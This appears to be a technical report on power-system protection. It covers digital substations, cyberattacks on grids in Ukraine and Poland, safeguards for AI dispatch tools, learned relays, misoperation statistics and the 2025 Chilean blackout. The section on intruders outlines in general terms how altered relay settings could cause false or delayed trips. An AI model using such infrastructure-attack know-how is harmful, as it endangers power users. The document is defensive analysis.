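The state estimator can often detect this kind of error. If meters at the power station show 1,500 MW leaving and the line meters show 950 MW, one set must be wrong. Arming from the estimator's result is therefore safer than arming from a single reading. However, if every reading from a substation freezes at once, the readings remain consistent with each other, and only data from neighbouring substations can reveal the problem.

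If the failures are independent, with the data stale for 10 hours a year and the lines tripping twice a year, the two would coincide about once in 440 years. Across 50 similar schemes, that becomes about once in nine years. The real rate is probably higher, because a storm can break a communication link and trip a line in the same hour.

Engineers can reduce the risk by arming the scheme from a meter in the power station's own substation and using the EMS value as a cross-check. They can also reject any reading more than, say, 10 seconds old. The time stamp has to come from the meter, because a gateway that stamps values when it forwards them would make an old reading look recent.

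The scheme needs a default for when a reading is missing. If it arms itself and a line trips at a flow of 700 MW, the grid loses up to 600 MW of generation unnecessarily. If it disarms itself, dispatch has to cut the flow to 1,000 MW, which requires a reliable reading from another source.

Operators might notice the mismatch, but their tools do little to help. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, found little correlation between control-room systems, so staff have to compare the outputs themselves. A disarmed scheme on one screen and rising output from a power station on another would each look normal. During a major disturbance, staff may also face hundreds or thousands of alarms.

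### Digital substations and shared computers

In an older substation, copper wires carry currents and voltages from the instrument transformers to each relay. IEC 61850 is a family of international standards for replacing much of this wiring with a data network. A device called a merging unit digitizes the measurements and sends thousands of samples a second over Ethernet. Relays use the samples they need and send their trip commands as messages.

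A digital substation makes some hidden failures visible. A broken copper wire to a trip coil may go unnoticed until the next fault if the circuit is not monitored, whereas a relay on a data network can detect within milliseconds that its samples have stopped arriving.

In Ethernet-based designs with merging units, even a local overcurrent relay needs communications to trip, because it depends on the merging unit and network switches. Any function that combines samples from several merging units also needs a common clock. One merging unit may supply several relays and the EMS, so the relays and the EMS no longer have separate sensors. Installing two merging units and two networks restores much of that independence at extra cost. Maintenance rules have not yet fully adapted to these designs. Hargrave reports that a NERC working group has been drafting a reference on how Ethernet-based designs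 fit the existing definition of a protection system, with a final draft planned for October 2026.

Some companies now run the protection of many lines as software on one or two computers. This saves space and makes updates easier, but a bad update can affect every line at the substation. A second computer helps if the first one's power supply fails, but PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report from the IEEE's relaying committee, points out that it does not help with a programming error if both computers run the same program.

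Suppose each of two relays has a 1% chance of failing to trip. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten comes from software they share, both fail about 0.11% of the time, or about 11 times as often. Buying the second relay from another manufacturer reduces this risk, though staff then have to learn two products.

### What an intruder could cause

Remote access lets engineers retrieve fault records and correct relay settings without driving to the substation. An intruder with that access could make relays so sensitive that they trip healthy lines under ordinary load. The intruder could also make them too insensitive, so that faults last longer and backup relays have to disconnect a wider area. A loss of sensitivity is harder to notice because it has no effect until a fault occurs, which might be years later. An intruder could also change many relays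 at once, while N-1 security allows for the loss of only one element.

In December 2016, attackers used malware called CRASHOVERRIDE to cause a fairly short blackout at a substation in Kyiv. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first publicly known malware to target an electric grid, and considers its direct effects unimpressive compared with what it could have done. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports that the attackers also tried and failed to disable protective relays. It interprets the blackout as a first step towards an attack on protection. The greatest danger would presumably have come when operators returned equipment to service without the protection they expected. This is an inference about the attackers' intentions, because the attempt on the relays failed.

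On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as intended only to destroy. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted substations that connect the farms to the distribution network. They were interested in protective relays, among other devices, and damaged the units that link the substations to the network operator. Security software blocked the attack on the heat and power plant.

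The wind and solar farms kept generating, but the network operator could no longer monitor or control them as designed, according to an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that CyberScoop quotes. Local control therefore kept the power flowing, but an operator might urgently need such plants to change their output on a day with dangerously high voltage.

Another attack that month did stop some generation. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and the heat supply continued. Investigators traced the intrusion to a private mobile data network configured to let any connected device communicate with any other. They found this setup was common in Poland and believe it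 is widespread elsewhere, so companies that treat such a network as isolated from the outside world may be mistaken.

### Safeguards for AI tools

AI tools for dispatch need grid data, and a badly designed data connection could give an intruder a new way in. On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI with the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends pushing data out to the AI system instead of giving that system standing access to the control network. A forecasting tool can then work from a copy of the data. If an intruder takes over the tool, its forecasts may be wrong, but the intruder has no direct path to the relays.

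A strictly one-way flow of data out of the control network does not suit AI-driven dispatch that sends its own commands, because those commands need a path in. That path should be as narrow as possible. For example, it could accept only output targets for a fixed list of power stations, within limits on size and speed of change, and reject anything addressed to a relay. A separate program that the AI system cannot modify should run these checks.

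The network can also separate reading a relay's settings from changing them. A company could require someone at the substation to enable each change, then compare the settings daily with an approved copy. That copy also needs protection, because CISA warns that engineering data such as network and logic diagrams stay valuable to attackers for a long time. A central database of relay settings, which would let dispatch software test new layouts, would be an attractive target for the same reason.

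The guidance also calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation when an AI system fails or its performance drops below a set threshold. For dispatch, this could mean returning to the conventional solver and to lower transfer limits. Relays should keep working from local measurements throughout. Staff need to practise working without the AI system, because CISA expects that relying heavily on it will erode their manual skills.

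Another recommendation is to limit AI control that has no human in the loop. A person has time to approve a dispatch plan but not a trip that must happen within a tenth of a second, so engineers have to do all the checking of a learned relay before it enters service. CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

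### AI already used in protection

PSRC describes two applications that were in use by 2023. Neither makes the decision to trip.

One commercial product uses a small neural network to detect whether an arc is still burning before a relay recloses a line. After an earth fault on one phase, some relays open only that phase and close it again about a second later. The two live phases can keep a weak arc burning on the open one through the electric field between the conductors, and if the relay recloses during the arc, the fault returns. The network recognises the arc from the voltage on the open phase. Its developers trained it mostly on simulations, but also on many fault records from customers.

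The relay weights and combines the results of the network and conventional methods, so an error by the network does not necessarily determine the outcome. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the wait before reclosing from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

The other application searches for distance relay settings. During a blackout in part of Colombia, a relay on a 115-kilovolt line failed to trip for a fault at the next substation. Its impedance readings also did not match the line length in the protection study, so the owner corrected the length to 6 kilometres and needed new settings. An evolutionary program generated possible settings, simulated faults with each, scored the results and used the better settings to produce the next round. It reached a solution after 22 rounds, and engineers used that solution to support their decision.

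A relay whose settings were found by a search program still follows a fixed rule. Engineers can examine, test and reject the proposed settings, even if they cannot follow every step of the search. The main risk is that the program never simulates a condition that later occurs, which can also happen in a manual study.

### Learned emergency control

A controller trained by reinforcement learning could also choose which customers to disconnect in an emergency. It would receive frequencies, voltages and flows from across the grid, and would be trained in simulation with a reward that penalises both unstable conditions and lost load. In principle, it could avoid feeders that export solar power, or shed half a block when that is enough. A UFLS relay cannot do either from frequency alone. Cassiadoro and colleagues list a US system of this general kind, HADREC, which applies deep reinforcement learning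 to real-time emergency control.

The controller makes load shedding less independent because it needs measurements and communications from many substations. One compromise would be to let the controller act first and keep the UFLS relays as backup. In the earlier low-inertia example, frequency took 0.8 seconds to reach the first UFLS threshold. A controller that could measure, decide and disconnect load in 0.4 seconds would have time to act, and the relays would still operate if it did nothing. The relays could not correct excessive shedding, so the controller would also need a fixed cap on the load it could disconnect.

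*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) tested learned emergency control without load shedding. Liu and Tian trained a neural network to predict the next five steps after each possible action in Grid2Op, the simulator used in the L2RPN competition. The training and test data came from 2,860 grid states after an outage. They replayed each state eight times with different actions, so that any difference in the result came from the action alone.

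Liu and Tian's controller could change generation, reconnect a line or do nothing. It cut the share of runs that ended in grid failure from 53.3% to 12.2%, close to the 11.1% for a reference based on the simulator itself. But the predicted number of protective trips was too unreliable for ranking actions, so they left it out of the controller's decisions. Trips may be even harder to predict on a real grid, where protection is far more complex than in Grid2Op.

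*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to open a line deliberately to stop a cascade from spreading. In simulations of 14-bus and 118-bus grids, opening lines reduced the risk, and a small group of lines accounted for most of the useful actions. Based on historical records, the method assumes that successive groups of outages are 10 to 20 minutes apart. That may be enough time to act early in a cascade, but the Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds.

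The reward also weights losses oddly. It subtracts about 1 point for losing one line but only 0.1 for losing 10% of all customer load. A controller trained this way could learn to cut off many customers to avoid losing a second line. The weights are easy to change once someone notices the problem, but a grid operator would need to agree on how much each kind of loss should count.

### A relay trained by reinforcement learning

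*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to make the trip decision itself on a simulated medium-voltage network with 15 line segments. At each step, the model could trip one segment or wait. It learned from a fixed archive of simulations, without trying out its own trips. The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates the value of each action and lowers the estimate for actions with little evidence in the archive.

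The archive held 4,507 half-second recordings of faults and other events, such as switching. The team kept 225 of them for testing, of which 214 were faults and 11 were not. Because a real relay cannot take back a trip, the researchers judged each model by its first trip and ignored everything after it. The table shows three versions that differ only in how strongly training lowered the value of poorly supported actions:

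| Version | Correct line | Wrong line | No trip | False trips in 11 non-fault events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 210 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Stronger penalty | 197 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Weaker penalty | 200 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

The default version found the correct line in 98% of faults, but it also tripped in 8 of the 11 events that required no trip. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the false-trip rate runs from 43% to 90%. On a network with 10 faults and 200 harmless switching events a year, the measured rate would cause about 145 unnecessary trips. The 11 events may not be typical of ordinary switching, but even a 5% false-trip rate would cause 10 unnecessary trips a year, as many as there are faults.

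The usual machine-learning scores did not reveal this problem. The default version made a false trip decision in only about 2% of the steps where it should have waited, but the model makes 9,600 decisions a second, and one wrong decision is enough to disconnect a line. The version with the stronger penalty had the best step-by-step score, yet it selected the wrong line 15 times.

The reward formula was meant to discourage false trips by deducting 100 points for each one, compared with a reward of 5 for a correct trip. Changing the penalty to 10 or 200 made no difference because the sampled training data contained no trips before a fault or during a harmless event, so the penalty never applied. A designer therefore could not infer from the formula alone that the relay would be cautious.

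The default model typically chose the correct line within 0.1 milliseconds of the start of a fault. That excludes communication delay, and light takes about 0.1 milliseconds to travel through 20 kilometres of optical fibre. The model uses 174 current and voltage signals from 29 points on the network. At 16 bits per sample, these produce about 27 megabits of data a second, which must arrive on time and correctly aligned. The design is therefore less independent than a local overcurrent relay and closer to a wide-area RAS.

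Oelhaf and colleagues tested the model on one simulated network, trained each version only once and did not compare it with conventional relays. They do not present it as ready for use, and they call for tests in which each trip changes what happens next and for many more non-fault events.

### Testing a fixed rule and a learned one

A technician can test a simple overcurrent relay by injecting a current just below its pickup, then one just above. If the relay operates only for the second, there is good reason to expect it to behave correctly at lower and higher currents too. The default learned model has 853,604 adjustable values and no single threshold, so correct decisions at 1,000 and 1,300 amperes would not guarantee a correct one at 1,150.

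Engineers would have to rely on statistics instead. To show with 95% confidence that a model trips falsely in fewer than 0.1% of harmless events, they would need to test it on about 3,000 varied events with no false trips. If they tested it on only 11 events and saw no false trips, the true rate could still be as high as 24%.

Real fault data for training models are scarce. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 kilometres of Chinese high-voltage lines, or roughly one for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 50-kilometre line would average one fault about every six years. Developers can simulate as many faults as they like, but real faults often differ from simulated ones, and a learned model tends to perform poorly on signals unlike its training data.

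Learned schemes also have to beat a very high standard. PSRC estimates that a learned scheme with a 99.9% success rate would still cause dozens of failures a day if companies installed it across thousands of networks. The committee also argues that conventional relays fail "predictably", which makes them easier to correct. The Florida tests support this, because engineers could trace the negative-sequence element's failures to the angle of the current and choose a different element. They might have to retrain a learned model and repeat all the tests.

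Learned protection has the most to offer where no simple rule works well, such as when a broken wire lies on dry ground, a fault that overcurrent relays can miss. The default model of Oelhaf and colleagues identified the correct line in 11 of 13 such high-impedance faults. Another version, with a longer measurement window, did so in only five. These results are promising, but they are too few and too variable to justify letting the model disconnect customers.

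PSRC recommends starting at less critical sites and comparing the results with a conventional method, and suggests monitoring a scheme for a period before it enters service. It also asks for tests on at least two critical scenarios with real data, which seems far too few for a device that makes its own trip decisions. A model that only raises an alarm for a suspected broken wire could be a useful first step. False alarms would waste a repair crew's time but wouldn't cut off anyone's power, and they would give developers some of the non-fault records they lack.

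## How often protection fails and how its settings are rechecked

Conventional protection, which a learned relay would have to outperform, also misoperates. In 2024, North American companies recorded about one misoperation for every 18 protection operations. That rate is a poor guide to how protection would perform in a crisis, because some defects have no effect until the grid is under stress. Dispatch also changes every five minutes, while engineers may review protection settings only every five or six years.

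### Dependability and security

Dependability is the likelihood that protection operates when it should, and security, in this sense, is the likelihood that it does not operate when it shouldn't. Improving one can reduce the other. A lower pickup lets a relay detect weaker faults but brings it closer to tripping on load. A long zone 3 reach gives more dependable backup, but in August 2003 relays set this way tripped lines that had no fault. A second relay protects the line if the first fails, but it is another device that can trip the line by mistake.

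Some changes improve both qualities, such as correcting a wrong setting or replacing an unreliable communication link.

Utilities have traditionally favoured dependability. A fault that stays on the grid can destroy equipment and throw generators out of step, while a well-connected grid with spare capacity can usually withstand the loss of one healthy line. An unnecessary trip is more dangerous when the remaining lines are already near their limits, so the right balance depends partly on dispatch.

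### Misoperations in North America

The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, explains how the industry counts misoperations. A misoperation can be a failure to trip, a late trip or an unnecessary trip, with or without a fault. All the relays that protect one piece of equipment count together, so a failed relay is not a misoperation if its duplicate clears the fault in time. The misoperation rate is misoperations divided by total protection operations.

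The counts below come from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) and cover 2024. The last column divides one by the other.

| Area | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Midwest | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
| West | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| Southeast | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% |
| Texas | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |
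| All areas | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The overall rate was between 6.3% and 6.7% in the four previous years, and NERC considers the improvement statistically significant. Regional figures for 2025 are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) gives a rate of 6.0%, up from 4.6% in 2024 by its own count. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected little change from 2024 in the Midwest. The western grid had 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter, or 4.3%, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

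Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation and that most misoperations involve line protection. The most common causes across North America are incorrect settings and relay failures. In its region, ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of misoperations to human errors in settings, logic, design or site work, and 44% to equipment. The site errors include test switches left open and settings loaded into the wrong relay. Companies could not explain many of the remaining cases, and those are likely to happen again because nobody has fixed the cause.

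A NERC working group plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, focusing on incorrect settings and relay failures. Ndusorouwa reports that the group is also considering a more detailed reporting form, but not before 2028.

### Why the rate is not a probability of failure

A year with fewer faults can raise the misoperation rate, because it reduces the number of correct operations. In the northeast, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased by about a third, partly because of flooding and a change in one company's reporting. But correct operations also fell, probably because of milder conditions and better tree-trimming. With as many operations as in 2023, the rate would have been 10.9%.

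The rate also combines two risks, unnecessary trips and failures to trip. Suppose a region has 944 correct operations, 50 unnecessary trips and 6 failures to trip. Its misoperation rate is 5.6%, but relays failed to trip in 6 of the 950 cases where they were needed, or 0.6%. The chance of an unnecessary trip cannot be calculated from these figures, because nobody counts the times that a relay correctly ignored a heavy load, a power swing or a fault on another line.

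Performance in serious events looks much worse. NERC found that 34 of the 60 transmission-related events reported in 2024 (57%) involved misoperations. This figure is biased upward, because a misoperation can turn a minor fault into a reportable event. A large disturbance also gives protection many more chances to misoperate. If 20 sets of relays have to respond and each has an independent 5.6% chance of a misoperation, the chance of at least one is 68%.

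Average misoperation rates can also hide higher rates at the highest voltages. In the ReliabilityFirst region, the annual rate on 500- and 765-kilovolt equipment ranged from about 12% to 30%, compared with 4% to 10% at 138 kilovolts. ReliabilityFirst is not very concerned, because the number of misoperations at the highest voltages is small and falling. That makes sense for setting maintenance priorities, but an unnecessary trip on these lines can do more harm because they carry the largest flows.

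### Hidden failures

In *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages*, Phadke and Thorp (1996) defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that causes a relay to disconnect equipment wrongly as a direct result of another switching event. Ordinary operation does not reveal such a defect. Engineers now often also use the term for defects that prevent a necessary trip.

A stuck timer is a simple example. The relay on the earlier 40-ohm line has a zone 2 reach of 50 ohms and should wait a few tenths of a second before a zone 2 trip. If the timer fails and zone 2 trips immediately, nothing happens under normal load, and a fault near the far end of the relay's own line just clears faster. But a fault in the first 10 ohms of the next line trips both lines. Phadke and Thorp defined the region of vulnerability of such a defect as the area where an event would expose it. They proposed using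 these regions to find the relays whose defects would do the most damage, so that companies could monitor those relays more closely.

A defect that triggers no alarm lasts until a test or a disturbance exposes it. NERC's maintenance standard, PRC-005, allows up to six calendar years between tests of an unmonitored relay and 12 for many relays that monitor themselves. If a relay develops such a defect once in 100 years on average, and a test every six years finds it, the defect lasts three years on average and the relay is defective about 3% of the time. Routine tests are less useful for finding wrong settings, because a technician normally checks that the relay follows its setting, not that the setting suits the grid.

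Later work by Thorp, Phadke and others proposed adjusting the balance between dependability and security as grid conditions change. Three relays would protect an important line. Normally any one of them could trip it, but when the grid was under stress, a trip would require at least two, so a single hidden failure could not trip the line. The drawback is that the relays would need a reliable signal from elsewhere to indicate stress.

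### Chile, 25 February 2025

Chile's national grid was supplying 11,066 MW when it collapsed completely on the afternoon of 25 February 2025. The grid coordinator's investigation, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), found that line differential relays had tripped both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line that had no fault. The line was carrying about 1,800 MW south, 90% of its capacity according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by one of the coordinator's managers. The grid was N-1 secure, but that rule covers the loss of only one circuit.

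Each circuit had two sets of relays. At 13:35 a communication failure disabled the differential function in the first set, while the second set kept working over a backup link. At 15:15:41, while the line's owner, Interchile, was trying to restore the failed link, the first set tripped both circuits as it resynchronised. The duplicate relays made protection more dependable, but could not prevent an unnecessary trip because either set could open the breakers on its own.

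Requiring both sets to agree would have prevented this trip. But it would also have left the line without differential protection from 13:35, unless the logic let the second set act alone while the first was out of service.

The coordinator says Interchile had not reported the work, and that it could have taken precautions if Interchile had. Interchile called the trip unexpected and was still investigating the exact cause when the study came out in March. In November, the coordinator released the final report of a technical audit of the line's protection, control and communications, according to Global Transmission (2025).

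The power moved to a parallel 220-kilovolt network and swung so widely that relays opened those lines too. Within about 1.6 seconds, the grid had split in two. The southern part was short of power, and several defences there fell short:

- **Generators** totalling 1,450 MW disconnected earlier than expected, according to Velar. The coordinator later ordered corrections to the under-frequency settings at three plants.
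- **Large customers** in the under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) scheme shed about 322 MW less than they had committed, on preliminary figures.
- **Small generators** on local networks reduced the load available to shed by roughly 450 to 500 MW. In the areas of six companies, the relays cut off 83.5 MW of generation, which made the shortage worse.

Another part of the load-shedding scheme disconnected 729 MW, more than the planned 649 MW. Frequency steadied briefly at 48.5 Hz, then fell by about 0.3 Hz per second to 47.5 Hz, below which Chile's rules let generators disconnect. The south collapsed about five seconds after the split.

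The northern part had too much power. Automatic schemes correctly tripped generators in three stages, but the north collapsed after about four minutes. *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* attributes the collapse to high voltage, while Velar's presentation attributes it to low frequency. Both report that generators tripped on overvoltage.

In *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout*, Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) simulated the same split with every generator and scheme working as the rules required. They concluded that the grid could probably have avoided a total collapse. All four work for the coordinator, whose board was facing charges from the regulator over the blackout, so a finding that blames plant owners suits their employer.

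But a university team reached a similar conclusion, and it also criticised the coordinator's side. Peña reports in the newspaper *Diario Financiero* that a 2020 defence plan had called for an automatic scheme to split the grid into two islands. The scheme was still not in service on the day of the blackout, and the team called the delay unjustifiable.

### How often each defence has to act

The risk from a defence depends on how often it has to act as well as on how reliable it is:

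failures per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

A demand is an occasion when the defence has to act. In the earlier two-line example, a remedial action scheme (RAS) has to act if a line trips while the combined flow is above 1,000 MW. Suppose the lines trip twice a year in total, at random times, and the flow is above 1,000 MW for 10% of the year. There are then 0.2 demands a year on average. If the scheme fails on 1% of demands, it fails 0.002 times a year, or once every 500 years on average.

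If new dispatch software used a cheaper schedule that kept the flow above 1,000 MW all year, the scheme would have to act on every line trip. With the same two trips a year and the same 1% failure rate, it would fail once every 50 years on average. Across 50 such schemes, failures would rise from one every ten years to one a year.

Engineers could restore the original risk by making the scheme ten times as reliable, but they could hardly prove the improvement from operating experience. Even to show with 95% confidence that the scheme fails on less than 1% of demands, they would need about 300 demands without a failure, which would take 150 years at two demands a year. They have to rely on tests and on analysis of each component instead.

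The failure rates of several layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If line protection, a RAS and UFLS each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together once in a million demands. But a schedule with very few synchronous generators could leave too little fault current for the line relays, let generators swing out of step before the RAS acts, and make frequency fall too fast for UFLS. If one demand in 1,000 happens under such conditions and all three layers then fail, the chance of a joint failure is at least one in 1,000 per demand. With two demands a year, that means at least one joint failure every 500 years on average, instead of one every 500,000.

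In Chile, the differential relays, generator settings and underfrequency load shedding failed for different reasons, but one disturbance exposed all these defects within seconds. A calculation using each layer's average failure rate would also have missed how much the load shedding depended on the time of day. The blackout began at 15:16 on a summer day, when small solar plants were producing power on the feeders that the load shedding was meant to disconnect.

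### How often engineers review the settings

NERC's standards set the longest time that may pass between reviews. The last column assumes one dispatch run every five minutes.

| Review | Standard | Longest interval | Dispatch runs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of each RAS | PRC-012-2 | Five full calendar years | About 526,000 |
| Assessment of the UFLS design | PRC-006 | Five years | About 526,000 |
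| Coordination of relays for faults | PRC-027 | Six calendar years | About 631,000 |

Some events require an earlier review. A RAS owner generally has 120 days to analyse the scheme's operation or failure to operate, and planners have a year to assess an event in which UFLS operated. But none of the three standards requires a new study just because dispatch software starts producing different schedules.

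Most of those half a million schedules resemble earlier ones, so engineers do not need to study each one. The bigger problem is that a grid can change a lot between reviews. From 2020 to 2025, solar capacity in Texas roughly tripled and battery capacity grew from about 1 GW to more than 17 GW, according to Texas RE. Wind and solar supplied more than 70% of the state's power for one hour in 2023, 39 hours in 2024 and 163 hours in 2025.

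PRC-027 also lets companies avoid a full coordination study if they compare present fault currents with a baseline at least every six years and study the places where the current has changed by 15% or more. However, engineers commonly calculate these currents with all the usual generators connected. If dispatch shuts down half of them on a sunny afternoon, the real fault current could drop by far more than 15% while the comparison shows no change.

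### Bringing relay checks closer to dispatch

Online security assessment could test the relays against the grid's present condition. This software starts from the state estimate and simulates the seconds after each possible failure, including generator swings and voltage changes. With relay models added, it could show whether a swing would trip a second line or underfrequency load shedding would act too late. If each simulation took ten seconds on one processor, simulating California's 2,200 single losses would take about six hours on one processor, or five minutes on about 75.

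Velar lists advanced tools of this kind among the coordinator's plans for its control room. The main weakness of the approach is that its models may not match the equipment on the grid. In the Chilean simulations, the southern grid remained stable with the settings and responses that the rules required, but the real one collapsed. An online tool that used the required settings would also have wrongly predicted stability. Companies therefore need to read the settings from the devices and correct their models after each disturbance.

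Tests with physical relays can find errors that a model leaves out. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator calculates the grid's voltages and currents in real time and feeds them to physical relays. When a relay trips, the simulated line opens and the simulator calculates how the grid responds. Replaying recorded waveforms, as in the Florida tests of relays near inverters, cannot show that response.

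To test whether dispatch and protection are compatible, engineers could let the dispatch software run the simulated grid and apply faults under the software's most unusual schedules. They should also interrupt and restore communication links, since the Chilean relays tripped while a link was being restored. At ten seconds each, 3,000 cases would take a little over eight hours, plus the time to reset the equipment. However, the laboratory can hold only a sample of the grid's relays, and tests there would not reveal a test switch left open in a substation.

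Until engineers have done these studies, they can restrict dispatch to conditions they have already checked. The limits have to cover combinations of conditions. Suppose engineers have tested a scheme at a flow of 1,600 MW with 100 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) of kinetic energy, and at 1,200 MW with 50 GW·s. Setting a maximum flow of 1,600 MW and a separate minimum kinetic energy of 50 GW·s would allow 1,600 MW at 50 GW·s, which nobody has tested. A linked limit would allow 1,200 MW at 50 GW·s and rise to 1,600 MW at 100 GW·s, once engineers had checked some points in between.

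South Australia's import limit, which depends on how much load UFLS can shed, already works in a similar way. The dispatch program can calculate what each limit costs, so engineers can start with the studies that would save the most money.
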